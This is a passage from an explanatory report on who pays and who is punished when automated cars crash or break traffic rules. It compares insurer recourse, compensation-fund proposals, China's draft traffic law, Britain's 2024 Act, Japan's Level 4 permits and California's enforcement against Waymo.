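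### How recourse works

An insurer usually recovers money by taking over a claim that somebody else already had, which lawyers call subrogation. It gets no better a claim than that person had. To recover what it paid Ben, the insurer has to:

1. find someone else who may be responsible, such as the carmaker, the developer, a maintenance firm or the road authority
2. prove a defect in the car, or carelessness by the company it is suing
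3. prove that the defect or carelessness caused the crash
4. show that it paid Ben a reasonable amount
5. do all this before the time limit runs out.

The insurer may still recover only part of the money. If a court decides that the software was 75% responsible for the crash and the taxi company 25%, because it sent out a car with a dirty camera, the insurer gets back $300,000 and bears the other $100,000.

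Some countries' rules for automated cars explicitly let an insurer that has paid a claim recover the money from others who are liable. Under Britain's 2018 Act, anyone else who was liable to the injured person becomes liable to the insurer, which has two years from settling the claim to sue. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, the injured person gets the difference. Since 2020, South Korean law has let a motor insurer that has paid for a crash caused by a defect in an automated car recover the money from whoever is legally liable. In both countries, the insurer still has to prove that the other party is liable.

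At the Japanese panel's fifth meeting, according to the Digital Agency minutes, Takahashi wanted to relieve victims of the burden of proof but leave it on insurers. Kozuka, the chair, doubted that it would work for courts to ask manufacturers and everyone else involved to prove who was at fault. He expected the formal burden to stay with whoever sued, and thought better procedures for producing evidence would help more. The European Union's new directive goes some way towards this. An insurer that has taken over a victim's claim can sue under the same rules as the victim, so it can also ask for disclosure of evidence and rely on the presumptions of a defect.

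The state can also be a defendant. Takahashi showed the panel a photograph of a pedestrian crossing just past a bend, where a driver cannot see the left-hand side until almost at the stop line. He said he would hold the government responsible for putting the crossing there. Harada, an administrative lawyer on the panel, said the state might also have to pay if it failed to update its safety standards promptly. Japan's Supreme Court has ordered the state to compensate coal miners with lung disease on similar grounds.

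### When a claim costs too much to bring

An insurer will normally bring a claim only if the amount at stake, multiplied by its chance of winning, exceeds the cost of bringing it. Suppose an analysis of the driving software costs $200,000 and gives the insurer a 40% chance of winning. If each side pays its own costs, the amount at stake has to exceed $500,000.

| Claims brought together | Total value | Expected recovery | Expected result after the $200,000 analysis |
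|---|---|---|---|
| One injury worth $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Loss of $180,000 |
| Ben's injury | $400,000 | $160,000 | Loss of $40,000 |
| Ten injuries worth $50,000 each | $500,000 | $200,000 | Breaks even |
| A hundred injuries worth $50,000 each | $5 million | $2 million | Gain of $1.8 million |

The last two rows assume that the same fault caused all the crashes, so one analysis covers them all. Even then, a hundred victims may be split among ten insurers, with ten claims each. Each insurer has little reason to pay for the analysis and would rather wait for a competitor to prove the defect, then use the same evidence. They could avoid this by sharing the cost.

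Most such disputes would settle if the insurer could make a believable threat to sue. Suppose the manufacturer would spend $150,000 defending itself against Ben's insurer and would have a 40% chance of having to pay $400,000. A trial would then cost it $310,000 on average, so it should be willing to settle for anything less. But it can refuse to settle if it knows the insurer expects to lose $40,000 by suing. If shared data cut the cost of the analysis to $60,000, the insurer would expect to gain $100,000 from a trial, and the two sides could settle for any amount between $100,000 and $310,000.

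Inadani told the panel, without giving figures, that an insurer may be acting rationally by not claiming when evidence is expensive. He doubted that voluntary cooperation between insurers and carmakers would solve this, because their interests differ, and he expected foreign technology companies to cooperate least. He suggested surcharges that rise with the seriousness of a company's misconduct, and rewards for whistleblowers, so that hiding evidence would cost more than handing it over.

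Newer driving software may make the analysis harder. Engineers wrote the decision-making part of older systems as explicit rules, which experts can check fairly easily. Some companies now use "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to controlling the car. デジタル社会推進会議's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), the Japanese government's plan for new transport services, acknowledges the criticism, made particularly of end-to-end systems, that it is difficult to verify afterwards why driving AI made a decision. The government still hopes to have several thousand of these systems in commercial service by 2030. An expert might not need to know why the software missed Ben, because replaying the taxi's sensor data through the same version could show that it misses him every time. The insurer would need the developer's software to do this.

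If insurers never pursue claims like Ben's, the manufacturer pays nothing for them, even if it is legally liable. Higher premiums for models that crash too often can partly make up for this, as with the thermal cameras, and insurers can charge them without proving a defect. But premiums affect the company that wrote the software less, and more slowly, than a direct bill would.

### Contracts between the companies

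Companies that jointly build and run automated cars can agree in advance which of them will bear a loss. A developer may promise to repay the carmaker for crashes that its software causes, usually up to a limit. The service operator may promise to clean the sensors and install updates, and to pay if it doesn't. These promises bind only the companies that make them, so Ben can still claim from anyone who is legally liable to him.

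A limit on how much a developer must repay can leave the carmaker with most of the loss. Suppose a developer agrees to repay a carmaker up to $5 million a year, and a bad update injures 30 people as seriously as Ben. If their insurers recover the full $12 million from the carmaker, the developer repays $5 million and the carmaker loses the other $7 million because of code that it did not write and may not be allowed to read. Once the developer owes $5 million for the year, preventing more injuries saves it nothing under the contract. A carmaker could demand a higher limit, but a developer with the best software on the market can refuse, and a start-up may go bankrupt before it can pay.

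These contracts are becoming more important because carmakers increasingly work with software companies. In Japan, Toyota plans to develop a vehicle platform with Waymo, and Nissan is developing end-to-end driving software with the British company Wayve, according to デジタル社会推進会議.

Japanese law leaves a carmaker in this position particularly exposed. The Product Liability Act covers software only as part of a physical product, so under the Act the carmaker can be liable without having been careless, but the software developer cannot. Yamada, Komori and colleagues (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, explain that the developer may instead be liable under the Civil Code's general law of wrongs, but the claimant would normally have to prove carelessness. A carmaker that has paid Ben's insurer may therefore be unable to pass the loss on to the developer unless their contract allows it.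 A developer that supplies a complete computer with the software installed might also be liable under the Act, because the computer is a physical component.

In the European Union, whichever company pays the victim can seek a contribution from the other under national law. Under the new directive, a carmaker that uses a small firm's software can waive, by contract, its right to recover money from that firm. The directive also covers some digital services that a product depends on. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) gives the example of a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, and notes that Japan still needs to discuss the subject. If wrong data from such a service caused a crash, a European carmaker might be able to share the cost with the company that provided the service.

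Japan's transport ministry has set some of the terms for robotaxis itself. Since March 2025, a taxi company has been able to use a contractor without a taxi licence to run its driverless taxis, provided the contractor is covered by a Level 4 operating permit and meets the ministry's conditions. According to the working group, the taxi company normally remains the keeper, and the contractor's position resembles that of an employed driver. Their contract must make the contractor jointly liable to crash victims whenever both companies are legally responsible. The taxi company is liable to passengers under the contract of carriage, but may recover any loss that the contractor caused.

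Suppose the contractor forgets to install an update and the taxi hits Ben. The taxi company cannot escape liability by saying it took due care, because the working group treats the contractor's carelessness as a breach of the keeper's own duty. The company's insurer pays Ben and can then seek to recover the money from the contractor. This should be much cheaper than proving a design defect, because the car's software history shows the missed update and the contractor must report its work to the taxi company every day.

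South Korea has not divided these duties so clearly. Seol Jae-yun (2026) reported in *iNews24* that Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of the Korea Road Traffic Authority, criticised the present law at a seminar in August because it scatters the duties across several statutes. He wanted a single law covering everyone from manufacturers to remote support providers, with each judged on whether they had done their own job. Such a law would help companies negotiate, since they would know their duties before deciding whether to pay somebody else to take them on.

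### Japan's plan to make developers responsible for recalls

Japan's transport ministry plans to make developers of automated driving systems share responsibility for recalls with carmakers, Nikkei Asia reported on 1 December 2026. According to ITHome's *消息称日本拟修订《道路交通法》* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, the ministry intends to submit a bill to the session of parliament that opens in January 2027. Developers would have to respond quickly and correct software and other faults. The change would mainly affect Level 4 vehicles.

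When one company builds the car and another writes the software, the carmaker may be unable to work out quickly what went wrong or how to fix it. The Japanese government is also short of time, because Waymo plans to start a commercial service in Tokyo in 2027 and Japan wants 10,000 automated vehicles in commercial use by the 2030 financial year.

The bill probably amends the Road Transport Vehicles Act, because that law contains the existing recall duties, although ITHome describes it as an amendment to the Road Traffic Act. Yamada and colleagues explain that the Road Transport Vehicles Act requires carmakers and related businesses to notify the ministry when they recall vehicles that, because of their design or manufacture, do not meet the safety standards or may soon stop meeting them.

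A company owes the duty to recall to the state, to prevent further crashes, and this duty does not require it to compensate victims. A developer that corrected its software the day after the taxi hit Ben would have met the recall rules, but the correction would not pay his hospital bill. The proposed law, as ITHome describes it, also would not make software a product or let an insurer recover money from a developer that had not been careless.

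The bill could still affect recourse indirectly. A developer that knew about a fault and failed to correct it would have broken a statutory duty, which would help an insurer prove carelessness under the Civil Code. A recall notice that identifies the fault could also save an insurer much of the $200,000 cost of analysis, though the insurer would still have to show that the fault caused the crash. Some developers may hesitate to call a change a recall if the announcement is likely to bring claims from every insurer that has paid for a similar crash, so the ministry will need a way to check updates that developers describe as routine.

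### Harada's fund

Harada proposed replacing individual recourse with a fund for crashes of fully automated cars in which it was difficult or impossible to identify the cause or the person responsible. Victims would receive as much as they do now. He thought that looking for one responsible person after each crash could leave the whole burden on whoever happened to be closest to it, and that fear of this would discourage useful activity.

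Users would pay into the fund because they benefit from the cars. Manufacturers would pay according to their responsibility and the risk their cars create, and the state would pay because it is responsible for roads and safety standards. A specialist body would analyse each crash. Its findings would help to set each group's share for the following year, but would not change who paid for that crash.

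Suppose the fund pays out ¥10 billion in a year, of which manufacturers contribute 60% and users and the state 20% each. If the analysts find that badly designed roads played a larger part in crashes than expected, the state's share might rise to 30% the next year and the manufacturers' fall to 50%, without anyone having to win a lawsuit.

If manufacturers divide their share of the cost by number of cars, no single manufacturer would gain much by making its cars safer. If a company with a tenth of the market prevents ¥1 billion of injuries, manufacturers together save ¥600 million, but the company itself saves only ¥60 million. Harada proposed adjusting each manufacturer's contribution according to a safety rating of its vehicles and programs. Careful companies' reward would then depend almost entirely on the rating, and if it measured the wrong things, they would pay for their competitors'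 crashes. He wanted the rating body to be independent of the state, partly to avoid the difficulty of enforcing Japanese law against foreign manufacturers, but somebody would still have to make those manufacturers contribute.

The fund would avoid litigation costs but not investigation costs, since somebody would still have to analyse the crashes to set the yearly shares. It would also create a new dispute about which crashes qualify, because a manufacturer facing a large product liability claim would have a strong incentive to argue that the cause was too hard to identify. Harada presented the scheme as an ideal, and told the panel that it would be very expensive and that he thought it was unlikely to be feasible.

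### Making manufacturers pay for every injury

Two American law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, proposed a simpler division of the cost in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). Under their scheme, called manufacturer enterprise responsibility, manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would finance a fund to pay for all bodily injuries arising from the vehicles' operation. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and the scheme would largely replace lawsuits over these injuries. It would begin once highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of those on the road.

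In the earlier example of a system with 20 injury crashes, a law that judged each manoeuvre would make the manufacturer pay $2 million for the five avoidable ones. Under Abraham and Rabin's scheme, it would owe $8 million for all 20. That is much less than the $24 million bill for careless human drivers, so buyers could pay more for the car and less for insurance, and spend less overall.

The scheme's main strength is that it gives manufacturers an incentive to make their cars safer. A manufacturer would save money by preventing any injury, including the kind JAMA called foreseeable but unavoidable. It might slow its cars down beside a row of parked vans, and no court would have to decide whether driving faster had been a defect. But the strength of the incentive would depend on how the fund charged its members. If each manufacturer paid according to its market share, most of the savings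 from preventing a crash would go to its competitors, as in Harada's fund without the ratings. Each company's contributions would need to depend on its own injury record.

A careful manufacturer would still pay for some crashes that nobody could reasonably expect it to prevent, and for some that its customers caused by neglecting their cars. It could stop a car from driving itself with dirty sensors or old software, but it cannot control what pedestrians do. Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether the payment is seen as a finding of guilt or as a cost of putting cars on the road. A company that takes the first view will object, while one that takes the second can add the cost to the price of its cars, much as insured keepers already pay for crashes through their premiums.

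The scheme would be cheaper to run than product liability because nobody would argue about software design. Some disputes would remain, especially when two manufacturers' cars collide or when an automated car hits a conventional one. Yokota objected to manufacturer liability in Japan mainly because victims would wait too long for their money. A fund that paid without proof of a defect would answer much of that objection.

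### Paying the state instead of the victim

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the Harvard economist and law professor Steven Shavell considered a future in which all cars are automated. He argued for an unusual form of strict liability in which the damages would go to the state.

In a collision between two automated cars, one owner might suffer injuries costing $100,000 and the other injuries costing $300,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner would pay for the other's injuries. Under Shavell's rule, each would bear their own loss and also pay the state an amount equal to the other's loss.

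| | Own injuries | Final cost if each owner pays the other | Final cost if each owner pays the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of A | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Owner of B | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The collision costs society $400,000. If either owner could have prevented it by spending $350,000, doing so would have been worthwhile. Neither owner would save enough to justify that spending under ordinary strict liability, but each would under Shavell's rule. The same logic applies to small risks spread over millions of journeys. In practice, it would affect owners through the price of insurance and the choice of a safer car.

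This proposal sets incentives more precisely than the others. It also saves some legal costs, since no court has to decide who caused the collision. But victims get no damages, so they would need insurance against their own injuries. That may be tolerable for car owners who can buy the cover with their motor policy. It suits Ben badly, because he was pushing a bicycle and would depend on his own insurance or a separate public scheme.

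The rule would also give people a reason not to report crashes. A victim who expects damages will report a crash, but if all the money goes to the state, both owners are better off if it goes unreported. Automatic crash reports from the cars would make crashes harder to hide. Careful companies might also object. If a fleet owner's car is waiting at a red light when another automated car runs into it, the fleet owner still pays the state for the other side's injuries. The IIHS found that driverless cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle in a crash, so while automated cars share the road with human drivers, much of what a good fleet pays could be for collisions that others started.

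### How insurance is changing

Insurers can already price automated driving differently without any of these schemes. In January 2026 Lemonade, whose discount Cruz mentioned, announced a policy that charges Tesla owners about half as much per mile while Full Self-Driving is engaged, starting in Arizona. The policy lowers the owner's premium but doesn't shift the risk to Tesla. At an illustrative 6 cents a mile, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would normally pay $600. If the software steered for 7,000 of those miles at half price, the bill would fall to $390.

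In China, Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association expects cars to eventually have two insurance policies, Li reported. The owner would buy ordinary motor insurance to cover the car when the automated driving system is off, and the carmaker would buy product liability insurance to cover it when the system is on. Cui compared this to a taxi ride for which both the driver and the platform have cover. Insurers now set premiums largely by the driver's age, experience and record of violations. Cui thought they would instead look at mileage, the difficulty of the roads and how often a person had to take over.

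This forecast goes further than the draft traffic law that prompted it, because the draft's rule for manufacturers covers traffic violations, not compensation. To set such premiums, insurers would also need the data that carmakers do not currently share.

Insurers may be able to influence carmakers through premiums sooner than that. Some Chinese companies advertise assisted-driving cars as "L2.99999", implying that they are almost Level 3. Guo Tao, an AI specialist whom Li interviewed, suggested that insurers charge more for models with misleading advertising and state the limits of each feature prominently in the policy. A higher quote might lead owners to ask why a car advertised as almost automated costs more to insure.

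Moving cover from owners to carmakers would also change how much money is available. Motor policies generally limit what the insurer will pay for each accident, whereas product liability policies commonly limit the total it will pay in a year. If a carmaker had $100 million of annual cover and a faulty update injured 1,000 people as badly as Ben, the losses would come to $400 million. The carmaker would have to pay the other $300 million itself, and if it became insolvent, victims or their insurers could be left with unpaid losses. A government that relied on such policies would need to set a minimum level of cover or provide a backup fund.

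When the system switches off just before impact, the owner's insurer and the carmaker's insurer could also each say that the other's policy applied. Britain's single-insurer rule spares victims that dispute. Insurers elsewhere could do the same by agreeing that the owner's insurer always pays first, then settles with the carmaker's insurer once they have read the driving record.

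## Traffic violations by a car without a driver

If an automated taxi runs a red light and hits nobody, insurers have nothing to pay, but police would still fine a human driver for the same violation. In September 2025, officers at a drink-driving checkpoint in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it, found nobody inside to ticket, and could only tell the company. California has since given its police a form for this situation. China, Britain and Japan have each chosen a different party to hold responsible in place of the driver.

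### Penalties designed for a person

Fines make violations expensive, and licence points eventually take the worst drivers off the road. In Britain, a driver who collects 12 points within three years usually loses their licence for at least six months.

Neither penalty transfers easily to software. Suppose 10,000 cars run the same program, and once a week each car enters a junction just after the light turns red. That makes 520,000 violations a year, or about one a minute. At three points each, the program would reach 12 points in roughly four minutes, even if its cars ran fewer red lights per mile than people do. Disqualifying one car would leave the same program driving the other 9,999. A points system for software would have to count violations per mile and apply to the whole fleet.

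Harada, the administrative lawyer who proposed the compensation fund, explained in the Digital Agency minutes that Japan's Road Traffic Act relies on criminal penalties far more than other administrative laws do. The Act consists mostly of drivers' duties, which nobody will owe once cars are fully automated.

He described two possible replacements. Legislators could move the duties to the car's user, as they already have for some parking violations. If a driver parks illegally and does not pay, the authorities can charge the user and refuse to pass the car at its next inspection until the user pays. The user is easy to find but has no more control than a passenger over how the software responds to a red light. This option makes most sense for things the user chooses, such as where to leave the car.

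Legislators could instead move the duties to the manufacturer and back them with criminal penalties. Harada worried that this would deter manufacturers too much, because each one would be liable for so many vehicles. A driver who runs one red light a year risks one penalty, while the manufacturer in the example would risk half a million penalties. His worry is most convincing if the law treats every red light run as a separate crime, and weaker if it treats the programming mistake as one violation or uses orders and civil penalties instead of prosecution.

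### China's draft law

China's government has chosen to hold the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations by a car without a driver. On 25 August 2026 it submitted a full revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. The draft has 170 articles, including a chapter on automated cars. *道路交通安全法首次大修* (Liu Yan, 2026) says it would be the first national law to recognise them.

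Article 97 of *Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation, makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the automated driving function is active. A company that believes a violation was unrelated to the function has to prove it. Article 95 keeps all other driving, including assisted driving, under the ordinary rules.

Most Chinese drivers would therefore notice no change. According to Cui Shuang (2026), in *自动驾驶写入法律意味着什么*, 70.5% of passenger cars have Level 2 features, and their drivers would still pay their own fines.

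If a camera photographs Anna's Level 3 car in a bus lane while the automated driving function is active, the carmaker is responsible for the violation unless it can show that, for example, Anna had turned the wheel herself. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Wang that the burden of proof belonged with the company "closest to the data". That seems right, since Anna could hardly prove anything about the software.

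But someone first has to establish that the function was active, and a camera records only the number plate. Under the draft's ordinary procedure, police notify the car's owner or manager, who has 30 days to respond. The chapter on automated cars does not explain how an owner would show that the system was driving, but it requires manufacturers to give police the data they need to deal with violations. If Anna objected, the police could check that data, though the outcome would depend largely on whether they did so for a small fine.

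The draft's general penalty for breaking traffic rules in a motor vehicle is small. It is a warning or a fine of 50 to 200 yuan, rising to 500 yuan in serious cases, and it applies to drivers, owners and managers. Under Article 103, the public security ministry, which runs the police, will work with other departments to write detailed rules for handling violations by automated cars. Those rules will need to settle whether a manufacturer pays the same fine as a driver, and what happens to licence points.

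If manufacturers paid the ordinary 200 yuan fine, the maker of the fleet that ran 520,000 red lights would owe 104 million yuan a year, assuming the police detected every violation. If they detected one in a thousand, the fines would total 104,000 yuan, or about $15,000, which is probably less than the cost of correcting the software. The duty to hand over data could therefore matter more than the size of the fine, because a car's records might reveal violations that no camera recorded.

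The draft also requires each model to pass a test of whether it follows the traffic rules before it goes on sale. Manufacturers must make sure that the automated driving function cannot be switched on outside its operating conditions. If officials later find that a system endangers road safety, they can order its manufacturer to suspend or end its use and to recall the cars.

### How the draft differs from the 2021 proposal

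The public security ministry had already proposed in 2021 that after a violation or an accident, the authorities should determine the responsibility of the driver and of the company that developed the automated driving system "according to law". Legislators left the provision out of the amendments they passed that year.

| | 2021 proposal | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may answer | The driver and the system's developer | The manufacturer or importer |
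| When | After a violation or an accident | After a violation while the function is active |
| Who has to prove what | Not specified in the provision | The company must prove that the function was not involved |

The new rule is much more definite but narrower. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* reported that the manufacturer would be responsible for accidents, but Article 97 mentions only traffic violations. Zheng says in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) that the provisions do not fully cover compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

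The rule also no longer mentions the developer. If a carmaker buys its driving software from another company, the carmaker is responsible when the car runs a red light and must rely on its contract to recover the cost. Kong Xiangwen, another law professor whom Wang interviewed, welcomed having one clearly responsible company but wanted later rules to define the duties of software suppliers and service operators too. Holding one company responsible is convenient for the police, but, as with compensation, if the contract caps what the developer owes, the developer may have little reason to correct the program.

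Zheng also thought the draft left the handover unresolved, because it recognises only two states, active and inactive. He wanted the rules to say whether taking over is a right or a duty, and what follows if the person does it badly. He warned that a carmaker might switch a system off or alter its data to avoid responsibility, and called for clearer rules on how long to keep data and how to prevent tampering.

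Experts expect the draft to make companies more careful, though not automatically. Li Wenlong, a researcher at Zhejiang University, told Cui Shuang that carmakers would have to turn traffic rules into technical requirements, test scenarios and conditions for releasing software. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, agreed that companies would have a stronger incentive but cautioned that writing responsibility into law does not by itself make driving safer. Cui Dongshu, of the China Passenger Car Association, expected smaller carmakers to struggle with the cost of compliance. He also thought the rule might bring Level 3 cars to market sooner, because a carmaker could advertise that it, not the customer, would be responsible for violations.

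The draft had not become law by early December 2026. The legislature took public comments on it until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). The proposed agenda for the November session, reported in 法治日报's *决定十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议11月2日至6日在京举行* (2026), did not include the draft, and Xinhua's report on the close of that session does not list it among the laws passed. Chinese bills normally go through three readings, and the draft has had only its first.

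### Britain's authorised companies and licensed operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for the software from responsibility for running a service. Before a car may legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must accept continuing responsibility for how it drives. This company may be the carmaker or the developer, but it must be of good repute, have enough money and be capable of doing the job.

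The car must be able to travel safely and legally, but the Act does not require perfection in either. A car travels legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low. An infraction is, broadly, anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were driving. Running one red light therefore does not show that the government was wrong to authorise the car, though running them repeatedly might.

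For journeys with nobody in charge, such as a Level 4 taxi ride, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. The operator can be the authorised company itself or a different one. If the taxi runs a red light because it misread the signal, the authorised company would normally be responsible. If it breaks down across a junction and nobody responds for an hour, the operator is probably responsible.

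The Act protects the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The user-in-charge loses this immunity after missing a handover. The immunity covers only the driving, so a user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence still commits an offence, and can still be responsible for parking illegally or failing to pay a toll. The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight, so an owner cannot avoid the rules by getting out and sending the car off alone.

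The government can respond to infractions in several ways:

- A compliance notice orders the company to take steps to stop the problem from happening again.
- A redress notice orders it to put right the damage or inconvenience that it caused.
- A monetary penalty makes it pay, up to a maximum that ministers set by regulation.
- The government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, or act against the operator's licence.

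This range of sanctions suits software better than a schedule of fixed fines. If cars from one company keep blocking a fire station, a compliance notice can require the company to fix the problem by a set date without taking every car off the road. The Act also makes it an offence for the company to give false information, so hiding the pattern is riskier. How well this works will depend on whether the regulator hears about violations that hurt nobody, and whether it has enough engineers to understand them.

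None of these sanctions has been properly tested yet. The full system is due in the second half of 2027, and in December 2025 the government was still asking for evidence on its detailed rules. In June 2025 the government brought forward small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the same Act.

### Japan's permits for Level 4 services

Since April 2023, a company that wants to run a Level 4 service on Japanese roads has needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that supervises the local police. The company submits a plan covering the route, the vehicles and the people who will oversee them. The commission consults the mayor of each municipality along the route. It must be satisfied that the service will not seriously obstruct other traffic, and that its transport of people or goods will benefit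 local residents.

The law treats no one as the driver, but it requires the company to appoint a supervisor, either on board or at a remote screen, who must stop the service if the monitoring equipment fails. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the fire service and the police and send someone to the scene. These are duties that a driver would normally perform on the spot.

When the vehicle itself breaks a traffic rule, the commission can suspend the company's permit for up to six months, revoke it, or instruct the company to change how it operates. After an accident, the local police chief can provisionally suspend the permit for up to 30 days. Running a Level 4 service without a permit is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million.

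Japan's first permitted service, a line of small electric carts in the town of Eiheiji, shows how strong the pressure to suspend a service can be. In October 2023 a cart touched a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service did not resume until March 2024, after engineers had improved the software that recognises objects. A human bus driver who did the same would probably have been back at work within days. Such a long suspension is practical for a few carts on a two-kilometre path, but a city with thousands of robotaxis could hardly suspend them for months after every scratch.

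The permit applies to the service operator, which may not have written the software. Harada pointed to separate powers over the manufacturer under the Road Transport Vehicles Act. If vehicles might not meet the safety standards, the transport ministry can recommend improvements, publicise the matter and then issue an order. It can also cancel the model's approval. To reach foreign companies, he suggested requiring them to appoint a representative in Japan. China's draft would similarly require importers to entrust the duty of supplying data to a body in China.

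The permits were also designed for transport services, not for someone like Anna who wants her own Level 4 car. She would have no remote supervisor and no plan for a commission to approve. Before such cars go on sale, Japan will have to decide who takes the operator's place.

### California's notices and the freeway ban

A 2024 California statute that took effect on 1 July 2026 addresses cases like the San Bruno U-turn. When an automated car with no driver breaks a traffic rule, a police officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must pass the notice to the California DMV within 72 hours. In California, "manufacturer" covers the company that fitted the automated driving system, so a notice about a Waymo taxi goes to Waymo, even though Jaguar built many of the cars. In China's draft, the term more naturally means the carmaker.

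The notice carries no fine. It lets the DMV, which grants the permits, see what the cars are doing. Ten notices about the same junction could reveal a software fault that would not show up in ten tickets paid by different drivers. But if a notice leads to nothing, the company has only some paperwork to do, so the system depends on the DMV's willingness to act.

In November 2026 the DMV used its power over permits to bar Waymo from the state's freeways, starting on the 11th, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

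Repeated incidents seem to have led to the freeway ban, which still allowed Waymo's taxis to use ordinary streets. The DMV said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective action and earlier restrictions. Waymo replied that these incidents had involved no collisions or injuries and that it was working with officials to resume freeway trips. It also limited its freeway driving in other states while it evaluated its performance.

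A traffic fine could not have had that effect. Suppose a robotaxi company gives 100,000 rides a week at $20 each, and a freeway ban reduces its rides by a tenth. A human driver in California pays about $500 for a red-light ticket, and the company would lose as much revenue each week as 400 of those tickets, or $200,000.

### Which sanctions would change a company's behaviour

| | Who answers | Main sanctions | Likely effect on the company |
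|---|---|---|---|
| **China (draft)** | The manufacturer or importer | Penalties still to be set; suspension, prohibition or recall of a dangerous system | Weak if the fines match a driver's and detection is poor; strong if officials suspend a system |
| **Britain (not yet fully in force)** | The authorised company, or the licensed operator for its own failings | Compliance and redress notices, monetary penalties, loss of authorisation or licence | Potentially strong, and adjustable to the size of the problem |
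| **Japan (Level 4 services)** | The permit holder | Instructions, suspension or loss of the permit | Strong for the operator, indirect for a separate developer |
| **California** | The manufacturer, meaning whoever fitted the system | A notice without a fine; restriction, suspension or loss of the permit | Slight from one notice, strong when the DMV restricts the permit |

Parking tickets offer some evidence of how companies treat small fines, because they go to a vehicle's owner and need no driver. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 of them in 2024, worth about $65,000. Waymo had roughly 300 cars in the city, so the tickets cost it a little over $200 per car for the year. A company may reasonably prefer to pay that than to make passengers walk further. Larger fines would make that choice less attractive, but a fixed fine large enough to worry Alphabet could ruin a small competitor, which is an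 argument for linking penalties to turnover or miles driven.

A more worrying example comes from Austin, Texas, where drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. By late November 2025, the school district had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses 19 times that school year, including at least five times after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but the company declined. In December, with a federal investigation already under way, Waymo filed a recall to correct the software. The company had reasons to fix the fault, including its reputation, but the district could not make it stop driving in the meantime.

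A regulator that knows a suspension may end a business will hesitate to order one because cars ran red lights without hurting anybody. In October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide within days, and its robotaxi service never recovered. A suspension may also do harm, since passengers who cannot take a taxi with a good safety record will mostly travel with a human driver instead. The freeway ban was a more proportionate use of the same power, because it removed Waymo's cars only from the roads where the DMV thought they were dangerous.

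## Criminal responsibility for deaths and the investigation of crashes

Taking away a company's permit does not punish anybody for a death. If the taxi had killed Ben instead of injuring him, his family would probably ask whether anyone would stand trial. The answer would depend on what particular engineers, managers or supervisors had known and done, perhaps years before the crash.

In Japan, the likely charge would be professional negligence causing death or injury, because nobody was driving. It carries up to five years in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million. A prosecutor could charge an engineer who wrote faulty code, a manager who approved its release or a remote supervisor who ignored an alarm. The company could not face this charge, because the offence applies only to individuals.

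### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Tamamoto, an official in the Justice Ministry's criminal affairs bureau, explained the offence to the Japanese panel in February 2024, according to the Digital Agency minutes. The accused must have failed to avoid harm that they could have foreseen in concrete terms, so knowing that software can fail is not enough. The court asks whether an ordinary person with the accused's job and expertise, who knew what the accused knew, could have foreseen the harm. In medical cases, it judges doctors by standard practice at the time of the treatment. For a developer, the equivalent would probably be how the industry tested its software at the time of release.

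The prosecutor must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant's carelessness caused the death. That is hard when hundreds of people work on one program. If one engineer chose the training pictures, another decided how likely a collision had to be before the software braked, and a manager cut the testing short, each can argue that the crash would have happened anyway.

Japanese prosecutors may decide not to bring charges even when they have enough evidence, after considering how serious the crime was and what the accused did afterwards. Tamamoto said prosecutors judge each case on its own facts, which makes a uniform standard difficult to write. Inadani replied that prosecutors in the United States and Britain also have wide discretion, yet publish detailed guidelines for some types of crime.

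Guidelines would not fully protect manufacturers, because a bereaved family can challenge a decision not to prosecute before a committee of 11 citizens. If the committee votes for prosecution twice, court-appointed lawyers must bring the case. This happened after a commuter train derailed near Amagasaki in 2005, killing 106 passengers and the driver. Prosecutors had declined to charge three former presidents of the railway company, JR West, but the committee overruled them in 2010. The courts acquitted all three, finding that they could not have foreseen a derailment on that curve. The case did not end until 2017, so a carmaker's managers could also spend years as defendants even if they were eventually acquitted.

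### What engineers could have foreseen

In its final report, the panel expected more foresight from engineers than from drivers, because engineers have more time to think. At the fifth meeting, according to the minutes, Imai distinguished what engineers could foresee when they wrote the program from what the company learned later.

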